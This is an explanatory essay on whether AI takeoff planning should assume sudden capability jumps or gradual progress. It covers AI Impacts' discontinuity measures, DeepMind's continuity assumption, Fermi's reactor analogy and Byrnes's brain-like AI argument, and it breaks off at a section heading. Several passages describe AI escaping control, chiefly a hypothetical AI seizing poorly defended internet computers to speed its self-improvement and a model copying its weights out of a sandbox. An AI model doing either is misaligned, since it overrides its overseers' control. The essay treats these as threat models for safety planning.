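# Sudden capability jumps as a planning baseline for AI takeoff

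## What counts as a jump, a surprise and a planning baseline

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers preparing for that period have to assume something about its course to make practical decisions, such as how soon safeguards must be ready and how many people to hire now. Planners have long disagreed about whether to expect sudden gains. Some expect AI to improve along measurable trends, while others expect at least one leap that those trends would not have predicted and want to plan around it.

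In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, explains why the dispute matters. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) One developer might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or one release of a single system might determine the outcome. Both scenarios arguably require a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely a jump is. But people often mean different things when they say that AI "jumps", and some use the word for changes that aren't jumps.

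### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A capability jump, or discontinuity, is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress: the number of years that the earlier trend would have needed to cover the extra distance. For a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year, the sum is:

jump in years = (level reached − level the trend predicted) ÷ yearly gain

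Suppose the longest range of any battery ferry has been rising by 2 kilometres a year and stood at 100 kilometres last year. At that rate, it would reach 102 kilometres this year, but a new ferry manages 142. The extra 40 kilometres equal 20 years of progress at the previous rate, on top of the one year that was expected.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reaches the same result by converting all the progress since the last record into years at the trend rate, then subtracting the years that passed. In its example, a measure climbs from 600 to 800 in five years, on a trend of 2 units a year. The 200 units equal 100 years of progress, so subtracting five leaves a jump of 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected gain arrives at once, there is no jump, because the technology has only returned to its trend.

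Many technologies, computing among them, grow by a constant percentage instead. The yearly gain in units then keeps changing, so the comparison has to use ratios:

jump in years = log(level reached ÷ level the trend predicted) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Now suppose the ferry's range doubles every year, again starting from 100 kilometres, so the predicted range for the next year is 200. A ferry that reaches 800 kilometres has four times the predicted range. That is two doublings, so the jump is two years. The 142-kilometre ferry, which was 20 years ahead of the slow trend, would fall short of the predicted range here.

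AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. On a trend that doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of 1,024. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI's abilities in software development at seven months. At that pace, a ten-year jump would mean a gain of more than 100,000 times over the prediction. A one-year jump would be a factor of a little over three, which is far below AI Impacts' threshold but enough to ruin a safety plan with six months of slack. So even if ten-year jumps have been rare in the history of technology, a planner in a fast-moving field can't conclude that smaller jumps worth worrying about are rare too.

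Choosing the trend takes more judgement than doing the division. AI Impacts' researchers chose by eye between a straight line and an exponential curve, leaned towards the exponential where the data were ambiguous, and started a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. Other choices can give very different answers. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). When data are sparse or noisy, almost any new point will miss the fitted trend, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

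Whether a development counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. A new cotton gin might greatly increase the weight of cotton that one worker can clean in a day but barely change the cost of the finished product. Because it is easy to find a jump in some obscure statistic, AI Impacts looked for measures that people plausibly cared about. It also excluded cases where a measure goes from zero to something, since otherwise the first scooter of any new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. Even with sensible measures, a development can look smooth in terms of techniques and still be a jump in results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, pointed out in a debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, contained little new technology but still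 broke the trend in Go performance.

### Jumps, steep growth and surprises

A capability surprise is a gain that a particular observer did not expect, whether or not it broke the trend. Surprises, jumps and steep growth are distinct, and the ferry example can illustrate each one occurring without the others.

Suppose ferry range has doubled every year for a decade, and everyone in the trade knows the trend. This year's ferry doubles the range again, adding more kilometres than all the earlier improvements combined. The growth is steep, but it follows the trend and surprises nobody.

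Range could also grow by a steady 2 kilometres a year for 25 years. A harbour master who last checked when the record was 100 kilometres would then learn that it is 150 and have to redraw the timetable. The change would surprise the harbour master even though range had neither jumped nor grown steeply.

In the final example, the ferry reached 142 kilometres when the trend predicted 102. Progress was 2 kilometres a year before and after, so this was a 20-year jump. It did not surprise the ferry's engineers, who had worked on the new battery for three years and knew the launch date, but it may have surprised their competitors. We can identify a jump from the technology's record alone, but to identify a surprise we also need to know what a given person expected at a given time.

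This gap between insiders and outsiders is widest in large technology programmes, which are costly, organised efforts by a state or by firms to reach a set technical goal, such as the Manhattan Project. Such a programme can push a technology off its trend by concentrating money and talent, and its secrecy can also make ordinary progress look like a jump to outsiders.

Commentary on AI often confuses these concepts. The Mail & Guardian's *The non-linear reality of AI* (2026) claims that AI "does not evolve gradually" but jumps, though most of the mathematics it offers as proof supports the opposite conclusion. It cites performance that follows smooth curves as models grow, training methods whose efficiency doubles about every 16 months, and world AI computing capacity that grows about 3.3 times a year. These trends are steep, but anyone who extrapolated them would have expected the results.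 The article's only argument for actual jumps is that large models sometimes show abilities that smaller ones lacked altogether, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is hard to classify. AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but grants that a fast enough loop would feel much like one. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, treats the loop and the jump as separate questions. In its summary, Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects the loop without the jump, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither.

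The distinction is sound, but the measure cannot always capture it. Suppose a score has doubled every year and then, through many small steps, quadruples in the next. Monthly checks would show the curve bending upwards, but someone who checks only once a year would see a single point a full year ahead of the trend, and may well report a jump.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he measured from when a system is roughly at human level to when it is far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

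Christiano proposed an economic test in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes some 23 years to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. He found only two, both before 3,000 BC, and the data for the earlier one are thin.

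The two definitions can classify the same events in opposite ways, because Bostrom's concerns what AI systems can do and Christiano's concerns their effect on economic output. Suppose AI below human level spreads through offices and factories and doubles world output in four years, and then one system goes from human level to vast superiority in a weekend. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. The labels are reversed if AI takes 20 years to go from human level to vast superiority, while regulation and old habits keep it out of most workplaces until those barriers fall and output doubles in a year.

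*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues a version of the second case, in which AI improves steadily but might make little difference to world output until it is close to transforming it. In a reply beneath the post, Christiano works out the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He assumes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI stood at about 1 percent of human output, so the total was just over 1. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the one-year doubling starts before a four-year doubling can finish. Christiano expected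 several frictions to slow things down in practice, including the time it takes to build computers and the tendency of people and AI to be more productive together than apart.

The estimated odds of a fast takeoff depend on how takeoff is defined, even with one forecaster and one model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gave about a 50 percent chance that AI would take under three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. When he counted only the tasks of AI research, that probability fell to about 30 percent. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make in each calendar year once AI has automated science. By that measure, even what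 is called slow takeoff would make the world unrecognisable within a matter of years.

Smoothness and slowness are also separate properties. According to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a smooth takeoff may even take less calendar time than a sudden one, because AI that becomes useful early can start helping with AI research early.

### Baselines, tails and the weight a plan gives them

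A baseline scenario is the one planners use to set a plan's timing, staffing and budget. A tail scenario is one they consider unlikely and prepare for with reserves or emergency measures. Planners can choose a baseline without being sure of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. He later raised that to 40 or 50 percent, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary between fast and gradual takeoff.

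A scenario's probability also doesn't determine how much of a plan it deserves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, compares AI to a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare thoroughly for such events without first agreeing on the odds, even when they think the events are improbable.

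Whether to make a jump the planning baseline depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the probability of the jump, as some invented figures show. A planner puts a 10 percent chance on a jump that would cause a loss of 100 units if it found everyone unprepared. A reserve team costs 3 units and would prevent half the loss, which is worth 5 units on average, so the planner should pay for it. Rebuilding the whole plan around the jump costs 20 units and would prevent 80 percent of the loss, which is worth only 8 units on average, so the planner should not do it. If the loss were 1,000 units and the probability still 10 percent, the rebuild would be worth 80 units on average and the reserve team 50. The rebuild would then be the better choice, with a net benefit of 60 units against 47 for the reserve team.

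The example also shows how to abuse this reasoning, since anyone can justify the rebuild by imagining a bigger loss. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost looks tolerable once human extinction is included in the calculation, although the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability. That is a good reason to estimate severity and probability separately, but a weaker reason to ignore severity. The case for some preparations also barely depends on the odds. Fist and colleagues looked for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the automation of AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.

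In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied the distinction to the possibility of superintelligence in 2027. He put the chance of superintelligence that could fully automate AI research arriving that year at somewhat under half, and worried that others had begun to treat it as the baseline. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027.

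Planners favour three different baselines. On the gradual view, they should assume steady progress along visible trends, with large economic effects well before AI far exceeds human ability, and insure against jumps. On the jump view, they should assume a sudden gain that earlier trends do not foreshadow, so the only protections will be those already in place. On the rapid but continuous view, they should assume an unbroken curve so steep that takeoff could be over in a few years or less; Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Christiano's recent forecasts have moved towards this third view. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, which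 would not require a break in the curve.

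## The view that gradual progress should be the baseline

The best-known argument for planning around gradual progress is still Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", although Christiano now warns of much faster gains. The essay forecasts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one. This forecast rests on two premises. The first is that a poor version of something is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would matter almost as much. If both are true, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that earlier AI has changed a great deal, and governments and companies will have had some warning.

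### Why a weaker system should come first

Christiano argues that the prospect of profit would lead someone to build the weaker system first. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, a less capable AI that could still transform the world would have cost half as much, and its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Someone would almost certainly have built it. The argument is strongest where investors can see what the weaker system would earn, and it has less force for a secret state project, whose backers may not care about selling an early version.

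Christiano applies the same reasoning to other routes to a sudden takeoff. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, one will be mediocre at it, so the research feedback loop should start weakly. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI may be quick to deploy, but AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate time. These arguments aren't independent evidence, because they all fail if the intermediate system is useless or exists for only a few days.

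Christiano considers human evolution the best argument for expecting sudden jumps. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans, but they don't build cities or do science. If AI just short of human level were as useless to a business as a chimpanzee, nobody would profit from it, and the first useful system could come as a shock. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Something that nobody has been trying to improve can improve suddenly when someone starts trying, but AI developers will be working on usefulness from the beginning. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the company opens one, sales rise overnight from almost nothing to millions, but only because the chief executive had ignored an obvious source of profit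 for years.

AI companies may have blind spots of their own. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one participant asks whether people will pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Developers mostly improve what they measure and what customers pay for, so they could overlook an easy way to improve a valuable ability that is missing from their tests. The eventual discovery would look much like the new sales department. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for abilities with an obvious market, such as programming, than for abilities nobody is tracking.

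The gradual view has practical appeal because it implies that planners can test AI that is slightly below human level, correct their mistakes and persuade governments to act as evidence accumulates. Astral Codex Ten argues that the slower the takeoff planners expect, the less they should spend on perfecting every technical detail in advance and the more they should spend on being able to steer governments and companies. But if progress is gradual, nobody will be in charge, because competition among many companies and states will largely determine the outcome.

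### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

The AI company Google DeepMind has built a safety plan on a more precise version of this view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make five assumptions about how AGI will develop. The last, which they call approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research and development effort, and data. A company that greatly increases all three should expect a large gain, but the assumption rules out a large jump beyond what those increases would predict.

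The plan can tolerate a sudden improvement as long as no model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The dangers that most concern Shah and colleagues involve complex plans, which an unreliable AI would seldom complete. If an AI's plan has ten independent steps and it succeeds at each half the time, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. At 95 percent per step, it works about 60 percent of the time.

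Sudden improvements must also be rare enough for the company to deal with each at reasonable expense, since it cannot sustain emergency efforts indefinitely. And they must be confined to narrow abilities. A model that suddenly became expert at finding software flaws might still be too poor at planning or deception to do much harm on its own, but a jump across most abilities at once would remove that protection.

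DeepMind relies on the assumption that progress will be gradual to decide which safeguards to build and when. If trends show that models are getting better at hacking, the company can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous. It can also strengthen the sealed environments its models run in before any model can copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. It can postpone work on defences against far more capable systems.

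If the assumption of gradual progress were false, tests on today's models would no longer expose the plan's mistakes in time, and the safeguards would have to withstand an AI of almost any ability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, eventually to the point where adequate protection is impractical. In the extreme case, where a single step leads from current chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

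Extrapolation also depends on knowing what current models can do. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, partly because millions of users will probably discover abilities that the developer missed. Models that a company uses internally but has not released don't get this check. An ability could develop over several generations of internal models and then reach users all at once.

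### Continuity does not mean slowness

The assumption of approximate continuity does not limit how fast AI improves from year to year. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump relative to time once AI can do expert research in machine learning. They don't think this would violate the assumption, because research effort would have jumped too.

The two measures can disagree, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI capability rises by one point for every 1,000 researcher-years of work. A company with 1,000 researchers gains one point a year. Then its AI systems start doing the work of another 11,000 researchers, and the company gains 12 points the next year. Capability has still risen in proportion to the research input, so there is no discontinuity in DeepMind's sense. But the earlier trend over time predicted a gain of only one point. The 11 extra points equal 11 years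 of progress at the earlier rate, which is a substantial jump by AI Impacts' measure.

The change would also reduce the amount of safety work done for each point of progress. If 100 of the company's people work on safety, that amount would fall from 100 researcher-years to about eight. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the safety work as well, so that preparation keeps up with capability. In this example, AI would have to do the work of 1,100 safety researchers to restore the old ratio. It would have to become good at safety research at about the same time as it became good at building more capable AI, and people would need reasons to trust its results.

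Faster research doesn't help parliaments pass laws faster, either. A law that takes two years to pass would fall two points behind at the old pace and 24 at the new one. So planners can accept approximate continuity and still reject gradual progress as the baseline for anything that moves at human speed. For them, DeepMind's assumption supports the rapid but continuous view as well as it supports the gradual one.

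### Why many parts should make progress smooth

Shah and colleagues' main theoretical argument for continuity is that AI research has many parts. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on it and employ thousands of researchers, and an effort that large tends to split into streams that work on smaller problems. Some of these problems are complements, so progress on one helps little without progress on the others. An AI that works on long tasks, for instance, needs memory, planning and the ability to notice its own mistakes.

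A simple formula shows how complements can dampen a breakthrough. Suppose overall ability is the geometric mean of ten components:

ability = (c1 × c2 × … × c10)^(1/10)

If one component improves tenfold while the other nine stay the same, overall ability rises by a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 26 percent. To double overall ability through one component, researchers would have to improve that component by a factor of 1,024. If overall ability normally doubles every year, the tenfold improvement puts overall ability only four months ahead of the trend.

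Other problems are substitutes, so progress on any of them adds to the total, and good luck on one tends to offset bad luck on another. Suppose each of ten streams of progress adds one point a year on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of one point. If the streams are independent, the total averages ten points with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the spread falls from 100 percent of the average to 32 percent. It falls much less when the streams tend to succeed together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the spread is still 74 percent of the average. Shah and colleagues expect the streams to be at least partly independent, so some smoothing is likely, but the amount depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

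The geometric mean also assumes only mild complementarity between components. Suppose instead that an AI is only as good as its weakest component. If nine components score 100 and the tenth scores 10, overall ability is 10. Improving the weak component tenfold would then raise overall ability tenfold, whereas under the geometric mean it would add only 26 percent. Progress in the other components can therefore add nothing to overall ability for years, then raise it suddenly when researchers improve the weakest one.

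Defenders of the gradual view can reply that developers would notice such a bottleneck and focus on fixing it, so the component would rarely fall that far behind. This is Christiano's argument about usefulness again, and it has the same limit: it works only if developers recognise which component is holding them back.

Shah and colleagues take seriously the related possibility that reaching some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. Their closest existing example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. The technique helps only once models pass a certain size, but average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow. The threshold is the size at which it overtakes ordinary prompting.

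Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' finding that large jumps have been rare in past technologies, as well as studies of benchmark scores. One of these, by Owen, found that combined scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold, although scores on individual tasks often were not. Twenty points is a wide margin for a safety plan, since a model expected to score 40 percent might score 60. Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, including GPT-3's results on a set of mathematical word problems. The examples they describe involved increases in training compute of roughly tenfold or more. These findings support the tolerances in DeepMind's plan better than they support precise forecasts.

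### A new method that replaces every part

The argument from many parts is weakest when one new method improves all the parts together. If all ten components in the geometric mean improve tenfold, so does overall ability. On a trend that doubles every year, this is a jump of 3.3 years, compared with four months if only one component improves tenfold. Averaging across the streams doesn't smooth out the jump either, because their gains are no longer independent.

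Shah and colleagues concede the point and distinguish two cases. The first is a new training technique within the current approach, in which large neural networks learn from data. Such a technique could follow a different curve from its predecessor and start well above it. They consider a large jump of this kind unlikely but do not rule it out. The second is a different approach to AI, such as one that makes little use of learning. They have no separate plan for that case and say they would have to reconsider their whole approach.

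Shah and colleagues expect the current approach to last mainly for economic reasons. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and companies have bought equipment and trained staff for this approach. A rival would start without most of these advantages, and investors have little reason to fund one while the current approach keeps producing results. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative that comes close to matching it. They admit, however, that rising costs could push developers to look for something cheaper, and that the history of science contains many changes of approach. These arguments help a planner judge how likely a change is, but they would not help a planner cope with one.

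New methods sometimes give warning. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, at first had no advantage over older designs at recognising images. According to research that Shah and colleagues cite, it outperformed them only when trained on far more data than ImageNet, a standard collection of one million images. This fits Christiano's picture, since the weaker version came first and anyone could study it. But how long the warning lasts depends on how quickly the new method can be scaled up. A company that already owned enough chips and data could go from an unimpressive trial to a much better system in a single training run. The large investments that make a new approach unlikely would then make the improvement from a new technique within the old approach more sudden.

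### Gradual effects, "unless and until" something changes

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defended a different kind of continuity in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul (Narayanan, 2026). He argued that people should treat AI as "normal technology", a phrase from an earlier essay with Sayash Kapoor, "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, a strong form of the research feedback loop. By "normal" he means that AI will affect the economy through the same slow stages as earlier technologies, though he expects it to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

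Narayanan describes four stages, in which models gain new capabilities, companies turn these into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations change to take advantage of them. The last stage takes decades, and he thinks it has not really begun even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could deliver power wherever a factory needed it, and to reorganise buildings, training and labour around the assembly line. By the same reasoning, no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

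Even a jump in capability could affect employment gradually, so gradual change is a reasonable baseline for a ministry planning pensions or retraining. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for society to reorganise. It is also weaker for AI research, because the companies that build new models can use them at once. A research feedback loop could therefore run for some time before the slower stages of adoption had much effect on it.

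Narayanan and DeepMind would also classify the same event differently. If AI automated AI research and progress became ten times faster, DeepMind's assumption would still hold as long as research effort had grown to match. Narayanan could count the same speedup as the discontinuity after which his framework no longer applies. Two planners who both say they assume continuity could therefore disagree about whether to abandon their plans.

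If gradual progress is the baseline only until something changes, planners need a way to detect the change. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, treats continuity as the typical case and recommends separate emergency measures for tail risks, including kill switches and staged deployment. He proposes five tests for whether AI has left its normal course: whether simple scaling models still predict performance; whether AI is materially improving its own training without human oversight; whether audits still reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years instead of being overwhelmed within months.

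As Makrehchi states them, the tests have no numerical thresholds, so two people could read the same evidence differently. Most would also give warning late. Scaling models fail only after performance has departed from its trend, and labour markets would take even longer to show the effects. The self-improvement test could give earlier warning, because AI would have to take over parts of the research before the results appeared in new models. But most of the evidence for it is inside the companies, and a company could keep a human formally in charge while AI did nearly all the work.

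## The view that sudden jumps should be the baseline

Makrehchi's tests would help only if the measurements changed before AI became dangerous, which people who plan around jumps doubt. Yudkowsky set out the case for sudden jumps in a series of blog posts in 2008, during a debate with Robin Hanson. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions build on one another over several decades. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours.

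He argues that an improvement may be no larger than the one before it but have a completely different effect, because it takes a system past a critical point. A planner who extrapolates from the earlier improvements will therefore be wrong about the one that matters most.

### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky's main illustration, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. So the size of the chain reaction after n generations is:

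neutrons = starting neutrons × k^n

When the reactor first sustained itself, k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky compares this with a k of 0.9994, which is only about a tenth of a percent lower. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the two values give very different results:

| Generations | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 549 | 1,822 |
| 5,000 | 50 | about 20,100 |
| 10,000 | 2 or 3 | about 403,000 |

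A real reactor also has a steady supply of stray neutrons, because some uranium atoms split on their own. The neutron count therefore settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k) while k is below 1, but never settles once k reaches 1. The settled level is 10 times the supply when k is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999.

Fermi's team saw both kinds of behaviour in one day. In the morning they pulled a control rod out of the pile in steps, one of them a foot long, and after each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out by another foot and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did.

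Fermi had used theory to calculate that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, so the jump in its behaviour did not surprise the people who had built it. Someone who had only watched the counters would have expected them to level off again. The formula shows why such a forecast is possible. As k approaches 1, the count rises ever more steeply, but its reciprocal falls steadily towards zero, and an observer can extrapolate to the point where it reaches zero.

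They could also control the reaction by pushing the rods back in, which absorbed neutrons and lowered k. The team had time to do this because a small share of the neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, emerge seconds after the atom splits. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,156 generations to double. Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Without the late neutrons, a generation would have lasted about a thousandth of a second and the reaction would have doubled roughly every second. The late neutrons keep a reactor manageable only while k stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost instantly, can sustain the growth by themselves.

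AI developers have no equivalent of Fermi's calculation. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* fairly objected that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions, while Yudkowsky had produced no such model. The reactor shows that smooth inputs can have abrupt results, but not whether AI has a threshold of this kind or where it would be. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treats the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence as an open question. The missing theory weakens the case for expecting a jump, but it also means that if there is a threshold, developers probably won't be able to predict it as Fermi did.

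### Where AI might have a threshold

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests several possible sources of sudden jumps. One is self-improvement, where the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible is the counterpart of k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. He expects the process either to fizzle out or to explode, because progress slow enough for people to follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

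More computing power could also push an AI over the threshold. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself will take another fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents more computing power. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made its work only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on far more hardware and contribute more to the next, so a process that had been dying out might begin to sustain itself. The example depends on the AI starting with little hardware. A company that already runs its best model across several data centres has much less room for a sudden increase.

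A jump could also come from adding a missing part. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. But he notes that the two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, and that evolution could not have built a working machine around a gear that did not yet exist. The gap might instead have resulted from a cascade, in which each change made the next more likely. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. The results could have come quickly without people becoming any cleverer or working any harder.

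*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a clearer example of a missing part, which is whole brain emulation, or copying a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A copy that is 99 percent finished presumably has far less than 99 percent of the abilities. Even without a missing part, progress could jump if only a few breakthroughs remained. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has listed four, including cumulative learning and the ability to manage one's own thinking. If the four were equal in size, each would cover a quarter of the remaining distance, but if they were really fifty smaller ones, each would cover 2 percent. The project's researchers have not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, so nobody can yet use the count to decide between the two cases.

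### Byrnes's undiscovered method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that takeoff will be sudden even without self-improvement. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent (much better than people at almost everything), no matter what developers add to them. He expects a different learning method to reach superintelligence quickly once someone discovers it.

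Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that at least one powerful and fairly simple learning method remains undiscovered. A fairly small genome specifies the brain's design, and that one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this.

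Byrnes guesses that the method would need about a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at roughly $200,000. At that rate, the training run would cost about $13,000, and tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

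Byrnes also expects that once the method first looks relevant to AGI, very little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, which would take a team of 15 at most two years, and he does not rule out getting there in a single training run. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

The estimate is so low because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Until it could reason well, it would be worse than existing language models, and nobody would pay for it. By the time it was useful, its developers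 would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence.

This directly challenges Christiano's case for gradual progress. Byrnes can accept that a worse version will come first, because he denies that that version will matter. Its developers would also have no reason to release it, because they would not need revenue to pay for computers, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

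Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who wrote *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), disputed this in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone to get an inefficient version working on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. That early version could already automate much of AI research, and developers could make it useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop.

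He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects smaller returns for AI that matches top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much.

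These figures weaken Byrnes's argument less than they seem to. If human-level training cost $13,000, then 300 times as much would be about $4 million and 38,000 times as much about $500 million, and the largest AI companies could afford either. The main disagreement is over whether the first working version will be cheap. Greenblatt's position is the more natural one, since inventors rarely find the most efficient version first, but Byrnes can point to the brain, which already runs on very little power.

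If Byrnes is right, monitoring large data centres would help only slightly, and regulators would have no early products to learn from. Researchers would have to finish their safety methods and their secure test environments while the new approach to AI still looked like an academic curiosity. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, so planning around his scenario means funding long-term research now.

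Planning for a sudden jump can also mean giving something up in other scenarios. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* illustrated the danger with two scenarios, one 90 percent likely and the other 10 percent. A strategy gives people a 1 percent chance of surviving the likelier scenario but makes the other deadly, when they would otherwise have survived it. The strategy adds 0.9 percentage points to their overall chance of survival and subtracts 10. Even someone who is nearly sure of a sudden takeoff should therefore ask what a plan would do in a gradual one.

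### The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

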